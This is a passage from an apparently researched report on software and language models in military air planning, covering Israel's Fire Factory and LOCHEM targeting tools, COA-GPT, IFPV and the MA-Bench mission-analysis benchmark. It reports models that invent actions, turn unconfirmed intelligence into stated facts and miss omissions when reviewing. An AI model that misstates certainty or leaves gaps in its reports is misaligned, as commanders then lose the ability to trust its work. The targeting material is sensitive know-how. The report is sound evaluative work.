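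### When an input is wrong

The best plan for the three flights relies on flight A having a 0.8 chance of success at task 2. If the cloud there is thicker than forecast and the true chance is 0.5, the plan is worth 1.8, while three of the other five plans are worth 1.9. The software still reports 2.1 because nobody has changed the number in the table. Its proof that this plan is best is still valid, but only for the figures it was given.

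Staff can check how much a plan depends on an uncertain number. The plan is worth 1.3 plus A's chance at task 2, and the next-best plans are worth 1.9, so it remains the best as long as that chance is above 0.6. This threshold is more useful to a weather officer than the total of 2.1, because the officer may be able to judge whether the chance could fall to 0.6.

Other methods include uncertainty in the calculation. *Stochastic Collection and Replenishment (SCAR) Optimisation for Persistent Autonomy* (2016) names three. A planner can use deliberately conservative estimates, require the plan to stay within its limits with a stated probability, or simulate it many times with varying inputs and average the results (a Monte Carlo simulation). These methods can lead to different plans. If A's chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5, the original plan is worth 1.95 on average and is still the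 best, but a cautious planner who enters 0.5 will reject it. None of the methods helps if everyone is confident that the chance is 0.8 and they are wrong.

Errors in the estimates also do not simply cancel out, because a solver that picks the highest estimates tends to pick overestimates. Suppose two flights each have a true chance of 0.6 at a task, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. The higher estimate will be 0.7 three times out of four, so the figure the solver reports averages 0.65, although the true chance is always 0.6. With thousands of possible pairings, the reported total is likely to be too high even if the people who made the estimates had no bias.

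### Fire Factory

Israel's military, the IDF, has said more publicly about this kind of software than most militaries have, though still little. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) described two programs, one of which recommended targets. The other, Fire Factory, worked from targets the military had already approved. It calculated munition loads, ranked the targets, assigned thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposed a schedule. An IDF official said that people vetted each target and each raid plan, according to the version of the article in The Japan Times.

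That description is close to a textbook assignment and scheduling problem. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), by four legal scholars, adds that Fire Factory analysed data about previously authorised targets, and places it partly in target development. No public account names the algorithm, which could be an exact solver, a heuristic, a model trained on old plans or some mixture. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) dates Fire Factory's first use in combat to the 2021 operations against Gaza. It also notes that the IDF has not given outsiders access to its systems, so they cannot determine exactly what the systems do.

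An officer identified as Colonel Uri, who headed the IDF's digital transformation unit, made the claim about its speed. He said that work which had taken hours now took minutes, plus "a few more minutes for human review". Inquirer Technology's *Israel uses AI to facilitate military operations* (2023) repeats the remark from another newspaper and does not report the size of the raid, the number of trials or any measure of whether the faster plans were better.

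### The target bank

An assignment program needs a list of tasks. Israel prepared its list long before the fighting. In earlier conflicts its air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks. In 2019 the government therefore announced a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build a "bank" of targets, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank.

By 2026 the target bank included many Iranian targets. According to a report in The Economist, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Israeli planners brought thousands of them to joint preparations with American planners and had already chosen munitions for each. The list included military bases, missile launchers, factories, the homes of Iranian leaders and civilian infrastructure. Its size and readiness astonished the Americans. A military source in ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was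 built for Iran* said the number of targets had grown by hundreds of percent since the 12-day war of June 2025.

Choosing munitions in peacetime leaves less matching to do on the day, but those choices go out of date. The same military source said that Iran had moved headquarters, missiles and senior officials since June 2025, and a munition chosen for a building may be wrong or pointless once its occupants have left. Intelligence teams kept updating the target list during the war, sometimes shortly before an operation, and the air force struck dozens of places that had not been on it.

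These accounts rest on unnamed insiders, and Hvylya reports The Economist's account second-hand. One of The Economist's sources, a European general, said that Israel gave its software more autonomy to generate targets than the general would ever have had. That remark concerns how targets get onto the list. An assignment program takes the list as given, so it will find an efficient way to attack a target even if the target is wrong.

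### LOCHEM

LOCHEM, a program belonging to Matzpen, the IDF's largest software development unit, connects this list to aircraft. Matzpen's commander, Col. Rotem Beshi, told The Jerusalem Post that LOCHEM had handled all the planning for attacks on Iran in the 2026 war. ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, which spells the name "Loham", reports that it links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces, so that commanders can plan waves involving hundreds of aircraft. Beshi told ynet that it first became operational in June 2025, after years of development, and that a plan made in it reaches the pilot as a mission. A companion program, Gantt-IT, manages timelines and helps prevent airstrikes where Israeli troops are present.

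"All the planning" is the newspaper's paraphrase. In its direct quotations, Beshi claimed less, saying that Matzpen's software "helped decide priorities" and helped combine the planning of whole waves. Every plan may have passed through LOCHEM even if it devised none of them. Neither article makes clear whether LOCHEM proposes assignments, as Fire Factory reportedly did, or mainly gives planners a common place to enter and check their own. When The Jerusalem Post asked how it had affected priorities among 2,600 military-industrial targets and 2,200 targets connected with the regime's hold on power, Beshi declined to give specifics.

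An unnamed senior official went further in ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, saying that strikes of this scale and precision would have been impossible without automated tools. According to IDF totals published by The Jerusalem Post, Israel dropped 18,000 bombs on Iran in 38 days, about five times as many as in the 12 days of June 2025. The daily rate rose by less than 60 percent, from about 300 to roughly 470. The comparison cannot isolate LOCHEM's effect because, by Beshi's account, it was in use both times, and American participation and the state of Iran's defences also differed between the two campaigns. Published target counts are hard to reconcile. ynet reported more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, while the IDF counted about 4,000 in the whole war. ynet's number may include American strikes or those in Lebanon, but the article does not specify.

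The American evidence has a similar weakness. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that Maven had identified which unit was best placed to strike a given target in Iran. Matching a unit to a target is an assignment task, but Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how, and how much, American forces were using such tools there.

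Independent analysts have assessed the results of LOCHEM's first campaign, in June 2025, without examining the software. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) records that Israel killed Iran's three most senior military officials and damaged air defences, missile forces and nuclear-related sites, many of them on the first day. Five days into the campaign, Binnie (2025) observed in *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* that Israel had not at the outset attacked all the known missile bases within range of its territory, and had spent effort on targets that posed no immediate threat. Even a perfect solver would have sent aircraft to those targets if commanders had given them a high value. A shortage of tankers or suitable munitions, or a fault in the software, could also have produced this pattern.

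## Drafting courses of action with language models

Commanders write orders in prose, but a solver works on numbers and rules, so someone first has to read the order and its supporting reports and turn them into tasks, values, deadlines and limits. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives, can do much of this reading. It can also draft courses of action.

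Suppose the order for the three reconnaissance flights reads: "Photograph all three sites before noon. Site 1 matters most. Stay clear of the hospital." A language model can turn this into three tasks, a deadline and a closed area on the map. It also has to choose a number to represent "matters most", because the order does not give one. If it makes site 1 worth twice as much as each of the others, the best plan still sends flight A to site 2 and flight B to site 1. If it makes site 1 worth five times as much, the solver sends A to site 1 instead. Both plans satisfy the order, and the commander cannot know that the choice between them depended on this number unless the tool displays it.

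### From a written order to a ranked list

A typical pipeline starts with retrieval, in which a search program looks through the staff's files for passages relevant to the mission, such as parts of the order, recent intelligence, doctrine and legal limits, and gives them to the model. If the search misses a document, the draft will not reflect it. Newer systems, called agents, choose which sources to search as they go. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched one called Agent Network to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent with a memory changes as it works. The system a staff uses may therefore differ from the one testers examined a few weeks earlier, even if nobody has updated it.

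The model then extracts tasks and limits from the retrieved text. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) gives an example from land warfare in which an order tells a unit to secure an area so that other forces can move through it. The model should list that task and its purpose, the river that limits movement, and the implied task of securing the road to the area. This step is easy to overlook when reading test results. According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, the tool that scored 97 percent for viability in a 2025 Air Force trial did so after its vendor had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material.

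In some designs, such as the one in *DUPLEX* (2026), the language model only describes the problem, and a solver makes the plan. The model extracts facts, a fixed script writes them into a formal planning language, and the solver searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The script guarantees correct syntax, and any plan the solver finds is feasible under the rules in the files it is given.

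In other designs the model writes the plan directly. A few years ago this failed on all but the simplest problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several generations of models 360 formal planning tasks, such as delivering packages by truck. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234, with far less computing power than the models needed. The researchers still checked every plan with validation software, because a language model cannot guarantee that its plan is valid. They accepted any plan that worked and left out problems that involve timing or numerical quantities, both of which an air plan depends on.

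The pipeline needs each plan in a fixed format, whichever program writes it. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) represents each course of action as a record with an objective, assigned forces and a chain of actions, each with a category, a target and a priority. A record can also contain branches, such as attacking or withdrawing depending on what a reconnaissance flight finds. Ordinary code can check that each squadron in the record exists, no aircraft has two jobs at once and no route crosses a closed area.

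If a check fails, the program can send the exact violation back to the model so that it can revise the plan. If the order itself is impossible, a person should revise it, because a model told to repair the plan may drop a requirement. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), a model translates an operator's command into formal logic, code finds the infeasible parts, and the model prompts the operator to change them.

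Next, the program ranks the surviving options. Vidra and colleagues score each one as 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. Suppose one option rates 0.8 for effectiveness, 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for risk, and another rates 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The second, more cautious option wins by 0.17 to 0.14. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first wins by 0.40 to 0.34. A staff that sees only the ranking cannot tell how much of it comes from the weights. Finally, the model writes an explanation of the recommended option.

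### COA-GPT

COA-GPT is an early and much-cited example of a language model that writes plans directly. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it at the US Army Research Laboratory using GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model. The prompt contained short excerpts from doctrine, the mission, a terrain description and a list of every unit on both sides with its coordinates. The model returned a plan name, a strategy summary and one command for each friendly unit. The model could order a unit to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

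The researchers ran the plans in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, on a map modified to resemble a land battle. Sixteen friendly units, including two aviation units, had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat across a bridge.

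In normal use, a commander would look at the plan on a map and type corrections, and the model would write a new version. For the experiment, the researchers gave every plan the same two corrections. In one, both aviation units were to attack the enemy's aviation. In the other, only the scout was to go to one of the bridges, and most of the remaining force was to split into two groups, each heading for an enemy artillery unit.

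Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without corrections, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, the best of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles. After corrections, the best version scored an average of 3.4 percent below a human expert. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the human and the other programs could react throughout the battle.

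The 3.4 percent figure therefore compares a written plan with a person playing the game live, not with a plan written by a staff. The corrected plans also contained the researchers' own tactical ideas, so part of the gain reflects how well the model followed instructions. The enemy followed a script, starting from positions the model knew exactly. Because the game is mostly deterministic, the 50 simulations of each version gave closer to five independent results than 50. The prompt asked for one course of action at a time, so the experiment did not test whether the model could give a commander meaningfully different options.

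The scoring was also crude, since destroying one enemy unit made up for losing one friendly unit. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decisions, warns that rewarding enemy casualties and captured ground can reproduce the errors of attrition warfare. It says evaluations of such systems should also cover legal and ethical limits.

The Army has continued to develop COA-GPT, and soldiers used it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders can now sketch their intent on a shared map. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) calls COA-GPT an experimental testbed that could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no measurements from the exercise.

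### IFPV

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several specialised agents. The system, developed mainly at Zhengzhou University in China, plans a raid by bombers and fighters on a defended command center. The Pathfinder agent proposes several routes that suit the commander's intent and avoid known threats. The Analyst runs a quick simulation of each route and estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time needed. The Planner uses these estimates to write a timed sequence of actions for all the aircraft. A rule-based Validator then checks the resources, timing and logic of the actions, and returns any violation to the Planner to fix.

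A plan that passes goes to a separate verifier, which runs it many times in an air-and-ground combat simulator. The attacking side follows the plan exactly, so the result reflects the plan, not improvisation. The defending side uses a small language model, retrained on simulated flights, to predict where the attackers will go and to direct its defences. In training, the researchers gave more weight to errors about bombers than about fighters, so that decoys would be less likely to mislead the model. The verifier scores each plan on success, losses, ammunition used and deviation from the planned routes.

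Huang and colleagues measure their headline gains against a single language model that writes the whole plan in one step. The success rate rose from 72 to 86 percent, a gain of 14 percentage points, or 19.4 percent in relative terms. The average number of aircraft lost per run, which they call "cost", fell by 41.7 percent, from 2.28 to 1.33. With 100 runs, which they list as their standard setting, a 14-point gap is unlikely to be luck, but the runs share one battlefield template and show little about other battlefields.

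Against the predictive defender, the full system succeeded 61 percent of the time and lost 0.84 aircraft per run. The next-best plan generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 49 percent of the time but lost slightly fewer aircraft, 0.75 per run. Dividing the work among agents does not always help. When the researchers removed the Pathfinder and kept the other agents, success against a simpler defender, labelled "No_Brain", fell to 65 percent, below the single model's 72 percent.

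The researchers also had a language model and human experts rank seven plans on paper, and compared their rankings with the simulator's. The experts swapped the top two plans and otherwise agreed with the simulator. The simulator ranked one plan sixth because of severe losses, but the language model ranked it fourth. The simulator ranked Plan 7 last, and the accompanying note describes it as a failure, but a separate list of success rates gives a Plan 7 the highest rate, 73 percent. If both refer to the same plan, these results appear inconsistent.

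The simulated setting is much simpler than an air campaign. The planning agents receive the position, condition and ammunition of every enemy unit, so the test does not show how well they would plan with a poor model of the enemy. The simulation is two-dimensional, with no altitude, and each run covers at most 20 seconds of simulated time. The simulator tracks positions, damage and ammunition, but not fuel, and it includes no shared tankers, crews who need rest or civilians near the target. Given these simplifications, the 61 percent is not an estimate of how often the system's plans would work in practice.

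### The South Korean architecture

Park and colleagues, of South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, designed a system that covers more of the planning process, from reading the order to recommending a course of action. They did not build or test the whole system, and they leave validation to future work.

Military and commercial mapping programs can already combine layers for roads, rivers and high ground, and armed forces already test courses of action with rule-based simulations. Park and colleagues propose adding to these tools a language model that reads the order, a model that estimates where unseen enemy units are, a war game that uses AI, and a screen that explains how the options compare.

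They state that current AI can generate "all possible" courses of action if it has the routes, enemy positions and available forces. They offer no experiment in support, and their example is a battalion attacking a hill. Taken literally, the claim is implausible for an air campaign, because there are so many ways to match even 20 flights to 20 tasks.

The proposal for estimating enemy positions is more useful. A model would learn from the enemy's doctrine where units usually go, adjust for the terrain and fill in units that nobody has seen. The map would show observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. The war game would need to preserve this distinction to avoid treating a guess as a sighting. If the enemy departed from doctrine, the estimated positions would also be wrong in ways that the terrain data could not reveal.

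Park and colleagues recommend a different technique for each stage rather than one large model for all of them. That makes errors easier to trace. If the final plan ignores a river, planning staff can check whether the language model missed it in the order or the war game left it out.

### Faults that code can and cannot catch

Generated drafts have some characteristic faults, and a fixed format lets ordinary code catch part of each.

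| Fault | What code can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | a squadron, base or target that is not in the records | a false statement about a real squadron |
| Infeasible steps | a breach of any rule in the program | a limit that nobody entered |
| Options that differ only in wording | identical assignments, routes and times | small differences with no practical effect |
| Unfaithful explanations | figures that do not match the plan | the real reason for the model's choice |

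A language model can hallucinate an action that is feasible. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), a paper on computer security, counts any action that does not help complete the task as hallucinated. Its examples include repairing a weakness that does not exist and shutting down a real component unrelated to the incident. Code that checks an air plan would reject an escort for a tanker that is not in the day's order, but it would probably accept an escort for a real tanker that does not need one.

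COA-GPT's prompt shows how easily a plan can include invalid commands. The prompt limits the model to two commands, but its sample plan uses a third, "move_unit". The sample also gives an aviation unit a command that contains an infantry unit's identification number. A few lines of code would catch both errors.

If a language model fails to extract the fact that a base has fuel, the solver may report that no plan exists, and a person will look into it. DUPLEX relies on this kind of warning. But if the model misses a sentence that closes an airfield, the solver lacks that constraint and may return an otherwise good plan that uses the airfield. The code that checks the plan can't catch the error, because it uses the same incomplete list of facts.

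Researchers disagree about how often language models offer the same idea in different words. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that individual models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models often give similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt look alike partly because they share a subject. In their test, 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas still exceeded the similarity score that the earlier paper had treated as convergence. A planning tool that filtered out options with similar text could therefore discard real alternatives.

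Comparing the records is a better way to tell whether plans differ. If "Bold Dawn" and "Steady Watch" both send flight A to site 2, B to site 1 and C to site 3 at the same times, they are the same plan under different names. Options that differ may still not be worth a commander's time. When Vidra and colleagues sampled eight plans at a time, on average only about two were not outclassed by another plan in the set. Their generator sampled plans at random, so the figure does not show how well a language model would do.

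Explanations are the hardest part to check. COA-GPT's template requires the model to explain why its plan is feasible, acceptable in cost and risk, suited to the mission and different from the others. The explanation comes before the list of commands, and a language model writes its output in order, so it explains why the plan is feasible before it has given any unit a command.

*RFEval* (2026) calls a model's reasoning faithful only if the reasoning is consistent with the answer and changing it affects what follows. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from models' written reasoning and found that most general-purpose models usually gave the same answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had special training in reasoning, depended on its steps much more, though less so on medical questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations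 still help other language models predict what that model will do. But researchers can measure faithfulness only indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary with the task and the model.

A staff can test a recommendation in a similar way. If the tool's stated reason for rejecting an option is fog at one base, a planner can change the forecast to clear skies and run the tool again. If the option still comes last, fog was not the deciding reason. When a formula ranks the options, the tool can show the formula's terms, so planners don't have to rely on the model's description of them.

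None of these checks works well on omissions, because an omission leaves no wrong sentence to detect. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) found that most failures in models' mission analysis were omissions.

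## What language models miss in an incomplete planning file

Counting omissions requires a list of what a good analysis should contain. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work for Scale AI, published MA-Bench, a test with such a list for each of ten invented crises. They used it to grade mission analyses by twenty language models, and the best model got 62 percent of the items right. MA-Bench is the most direct published measurement of how well these models plan from incomplete and partly contradictory documents.

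Officers already try language models on mission analysis. According to an experiment in Small Wars Journal, the models speed up the text-heavy parts, though people still have to validate the results. War on the Rocks reported that students at the Marine Corps' staff college were more likely to use a model for mission analysis than for later planning steps. They were also more likely to use it outside their own specialty, where they are probably least able to notice a gap.

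### Ten invented crises

Each scenario is a packet of ten to twelve documents, including an intelligence summary, lists of the forces available, a country study, the order that starts the operation and the commander's first guidance. The longest packet has about 243,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. The scenarios use invented events involving real places and governments. In one called Gulf Guardian, Russia and China veto a UN resolution to protect Cuban civilians, and the US president declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change, which the national leadership has not approved, and keep them separate from the operation to protect civilians.

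The packets are incomplete on purpose. Some reports are labeled as unconfirmed, and some figures from different offices conflict. The model had to use them to write a brief of at most 3,000 words under twelve headings, including tasks, limits, facts, assumptions, risks and the information the commander still needs. Its instructions were to distinguish assumptions sharply from facts and to point out what information was missing from the documents.

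Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the briefs and sorted them into three tiers. A single document states each tier 1 answer outright, as with the no-fly zone. The planner has to assemble tier 2 answers from several facts and infer tier 3 answers, which do not appear in any document. One tier 3 item checks whether the brief identifies the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a regime change that may never be ordered.

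Each item also has a weight. A requirement is worth 9 points if it is critically important, 5 if it is important and 2 if it is slightly important. Another 157 items describe wrong moves, which cost 5 or 9 points each. The score is:

(points for requirements met − points for wrong moves made) ÷ (points for all requirements)

Suppose a rubric has three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and deducts 9 points for a particular wrong move. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the wrong move scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the wrong move scores half that, (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44.

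The 62 percent is the unweighted share of correct items, with each avoided mistake counted as correct. A blank page would get about 12 percent on this measure and a weighted score of 0.

### Where the models fell short

Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, had the highest weighted score, 0.574. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514. Gemma 4 31B scored lowest of the twenty, at 0.302. With only ten scenarios, each score has a margin of about 0.08 either way, so the order of the top few models could easily be due to chance.

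Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58.1 percent of the tier 1 requirements, 49.0 percent of tier 2 and 33.4 percent of tier 3. The tier 1 figure is perhaps more surprising than the tier 3 figure. Tier 1 covers facts written plainly in one document, and the briefs missed about four in ten of them, a problem that better reasoning alone may not fix.

The results also varied by heading:

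| Part of the brief | Requirements met | Wrong moves made, as a share of opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the operation | 72% | 21% |
| Higher command's mission and intent | 66% | 22% |
| Known facts | 49% | 44% |
| Assumptions | 42% | 29% |
| Forces and resources | 41% | 28% |
| Information the commander still needs | 31% | 15% |

The row on forces and resources is the closest to air planning, because it includes whether forces and supplies can arrive in time. Models were weakest at naming what the commander still needs to know. American doctrine calls these items the commander's critical information requirements, and each should be tied to a decision that the answer could change. In Gulf Guardian, the experts wanted the brief to include two questions, whether the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* and its escorts would be available and whether the plans for operations ashore and regime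 change were ready, and to tie both to the recommendation the commander would make to national leaders. One brief by Claude Opus 5 included the question about the ships but left out the plans and the decision. If a question isn't tied to a decision, intelligence staff cannot tell how soon they need the answer.

Scale AI reports a similar weakness on another of its tests, HiL-Bench. Agents that did well with complete instructions fell to 4 percent when key details were missing, and they did not ask for help.

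A model that meets more requirements does not necessarily make fewer wrong moves. Kimi K3 met slightly more requirements than GPT-6 Astra but made 5.0 wrong moves per brief, compared with Astra's 3.1, the lowest of any model. The average was about four. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter stopped nine of its 50 briefs in mid-sentence without a message explaining why, including all five for one scenario.

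Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also sorted the 31,882 unmet requirements by searching for keywords in the grader's explanations. About 60 percent were outright omissions, 8 percent were incomplete answers and under 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. The search could not classify most of the rest.

That 60 percent partly reflects how the experts built the test. A model that fails a requirement to include something has usually left it out, and the rubrics contain seven times as many requirements as wrong moves. Medical researchers have had the same problem when auditing software that drafts doctors' notes. *One note in three* (2026) points out that the published mix of errors depends on what reviewers were looking for. MA-Bench is good evidence that models leave out a great deal, but weaker evidence on the ratio of omissions to errors.

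### Seven governments in one table

A reviewer might miss one of the omissions in Gulf Guardian because the brief, by Claude Opus 5, cites the relevant paragraph of the packet three times. A table in that paragraph names seven partner governments. The United Kingdom, Jamaica, the Dominican Republic, Colombia and Mexico offer patrols or coordination, and Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas are willing to take in Cubans. The brief names none of them and refers only to "willing regional partners".

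A reviewer who checked those citations would find that each one leads to the right paragraph and that nothing in the brief contradicts it. If the brief had wrongly named Brazil as a partner, the same check would have exposed the mistake, because the reviewer would have looked for Brazil in the table. To catch the omission, the reviewer must read the table and decide what in it belongs in the brief. Doing this for a whole packet amounts to repeating the mission analysis. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about legal drafts, where a reader can look up a false citation but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research.

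Another brief by the same model on the same scenario named all seven governments. So the model could find the names and fit them within the word limit, but it did not do so reliably. Comparing several drafts would have exposed this gap, but it would not expose a gap that every draft shared.

Giving the review to a second language model does not solve the problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a fact in notes from medical consultations, then tested whether eight designs of model reviewer would score the changed note below the original. The reviewers did so 79 to 94 percent of the time for additions and alterations, but only 50 to 63 percent for omissions, where guessing would give 50 percent. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewing answer keys caught 71 to 86 percent of planted wrong entries and 10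 to 15 percent of planted omissions.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with lines removed. The models identified missing lines much less accurately than inserted ones. The researchers suggested that the attention mechanism, which a language model uses to relate pieces of text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results considerably, but a planning staff can't add these placeholders because it doesn't know where the gaps are.

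People may be less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

A model reviewer detected more omissions when Fox and colleagues had it first list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. Even with the better of two methods, though, it detected omissions in only 37 percent of the affected notes. MA-Bench's grader uses a stronger list, written by experts. A staff in a real crisis has no such list, but it could write a short one before reading the machine's draft, covering for instance every base, partner and deadline in the file, and then check the draft against it.

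### When an unconfirmed report becomes a fact

Mission analysis separates facts from assumptions because staffs build on facts but try to confirm assumptions, and may prepare an alternative in case an assumption proves false. In one MA-Bench scenario, the intelligence summary blames an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence. A brief that presents this as confirmed loses 9 points for a critically detrimental wrong move.

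Models made this error in 44 percent of possible cases under the heading for known facts, compared with 27 percent across the whole brief. They did so even though their instructions told them to keep facts and assumptions apart.

Suppose the staff writing an air plan has an unconfirmed report that a neighbouring country will open a base to tankers, and thinks this is 70 percent likely. A plan that uses the base supports 10 missions if it opens and 4 if it does not. A plan that avoids the base supports 8 either way.

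With the uncertainty included, the first plan supports 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 missions on average, barely more than the safe plan's 8. If the chance of a yes were below two thirds, the safe plan would be better. If the staff can get a definite answer before choosing, it will use the base when the answer is yes and the safe plan when it is no. That gives an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 missions, 1.2 more than the first plan gives without the answer.

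If a language model lists the base as available, the comparison becomes 10 against 8. The first plan looks clearly better, and nobody has a reason to ask the neighbouring country or to keep the safe plan ready. All the courses of action may use the base, and the wargame won't test what happens if it stays closed. The tanker schedule and the air tasking order then depend on the base. By then several documents list it as available, but only because that information was copied from the same brief.

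Human analysts have made this mistake too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, a Senate panel found that American intelligence agencies had based assessments of Iraq's weapons on earlier ones without carrying over their uncertainty, a fault known as "layering".

Language models can add to the problem by rephrasing text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword scientific findings and radiology reports while keeping the meaning. Most of the models made the text sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it sound less certain. With the radiology sentences, the shift grew over repeated rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of them after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. A planning pipeline may likewise rewrite a report several times, for instance as a summary, a brief and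 then the explanation of a course of action.

Explicitly telling the models to preserve certainty made them about as likely to lower it as to raise it, but they still changed it in about 40 percent of the scientific sentences they rewrote. Belem and colleagues did not test military text, and the rates varied a lot between tasks. When models rewrote whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of the statements. A safer design would store the source's confidence in a separate field that the model cannot edit and show it beside the text.

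### How reliable the scores are

A language model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs. It was given the rubric and the brief but not the packet. To test it, four trained planners graded the same 190 items under the same conditions. The planners agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They split two against two on 26 items. On the other 164, GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time. Adding it as a fifth grader barely changed the panel's agreement.

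So the grader agrees with the planners about as well as they agree with each other, which is a modest standard. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also chose the grader's instructions using the same sample, which may make the agreement look slightly better than it is. When Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the briefs, it was generally more lenient but ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than the 62 percent.

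The count of wrong moves is much less reliable. Agreement between GPT-5.6 and the planners fell to a kappa of 0.37 on detrimental moves and 0.21 on critically detrimental ones. The published percentages imply that the planners' majority found 7 wrong moves in 42 verdicts, while GPT-5.6 found 19. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement to confusing wording, because "passing" one of these items means making the mistake. They corrected thirteen items before the main grading.

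The grading format may also inflate the count. GPT-5.6 lists only the items that a brief fails, and every unlisted item counts as passed. A brief therefore gets undeserved credit when GPT-5.6 omits a requirement it failed, and is counted as making a wrong move when GPT-5.6 omits one it avoided. The true average could be well below four per brief. The 44 percent for known facts has the same weakness and appears to rest on only 13 different items.

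The word limit accounts for some of the omissions, because anything after 3,000 words did not count and 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs ran over. Without the limit, the average model's score rose by about 0.1, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with a score of 0.699. But a commander needs a brief short enough to read, so choosing what to leave out is part of the job. Models met only 28 percent of the information requirements even in briefs that stayed within the limit, so the limit does not explain that weakness.

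No human staff wrote a brief for comparison, because that would take a planning team a week or more. A good staff might score 90 percent under the same limit, or it might score 65. By contrast, no examiner failed any of the four commercial models that faculty panels examined orally at the US Army War College (2026). One was Gemini 3.1, whose Pro version got 41 percent of the items right in MA-Bench. The two results can both be correct, because an oral examiner can ask about something the candidate left out, which gives the candidate a second chance that a written brief does not allow.

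Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) announced that the company had won the main contract for a Pentagon program to use AI in military planning. In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded it a further $500 million contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). In *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* (2026), Scale AI staff members Tadross and Jonker argue that the military needs teams of specialised agents, not just larger models. Single models' poor results on MA-Bench fit that argument, but the test can also grade teams of agents and might show that they do no better.

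Meta, which makes the top-scoring model, Muse Spark, bought a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale AI in June 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The MA-Bench paper does not discuss this connection. Muse Spark also ranked first when Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, regraded the briefs, so grader bias is unlikely to explain its top score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released the packets, the rubrics and every graded brief, so outsiders can check further.

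The ten scenarios are joint operations, and the results don't report air planning separately. They also stop at mission analysis, so they don't measure whether a model that missed a partner or a deadline would then produce a worse course of action.

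## Testing plans against a simulated opponent

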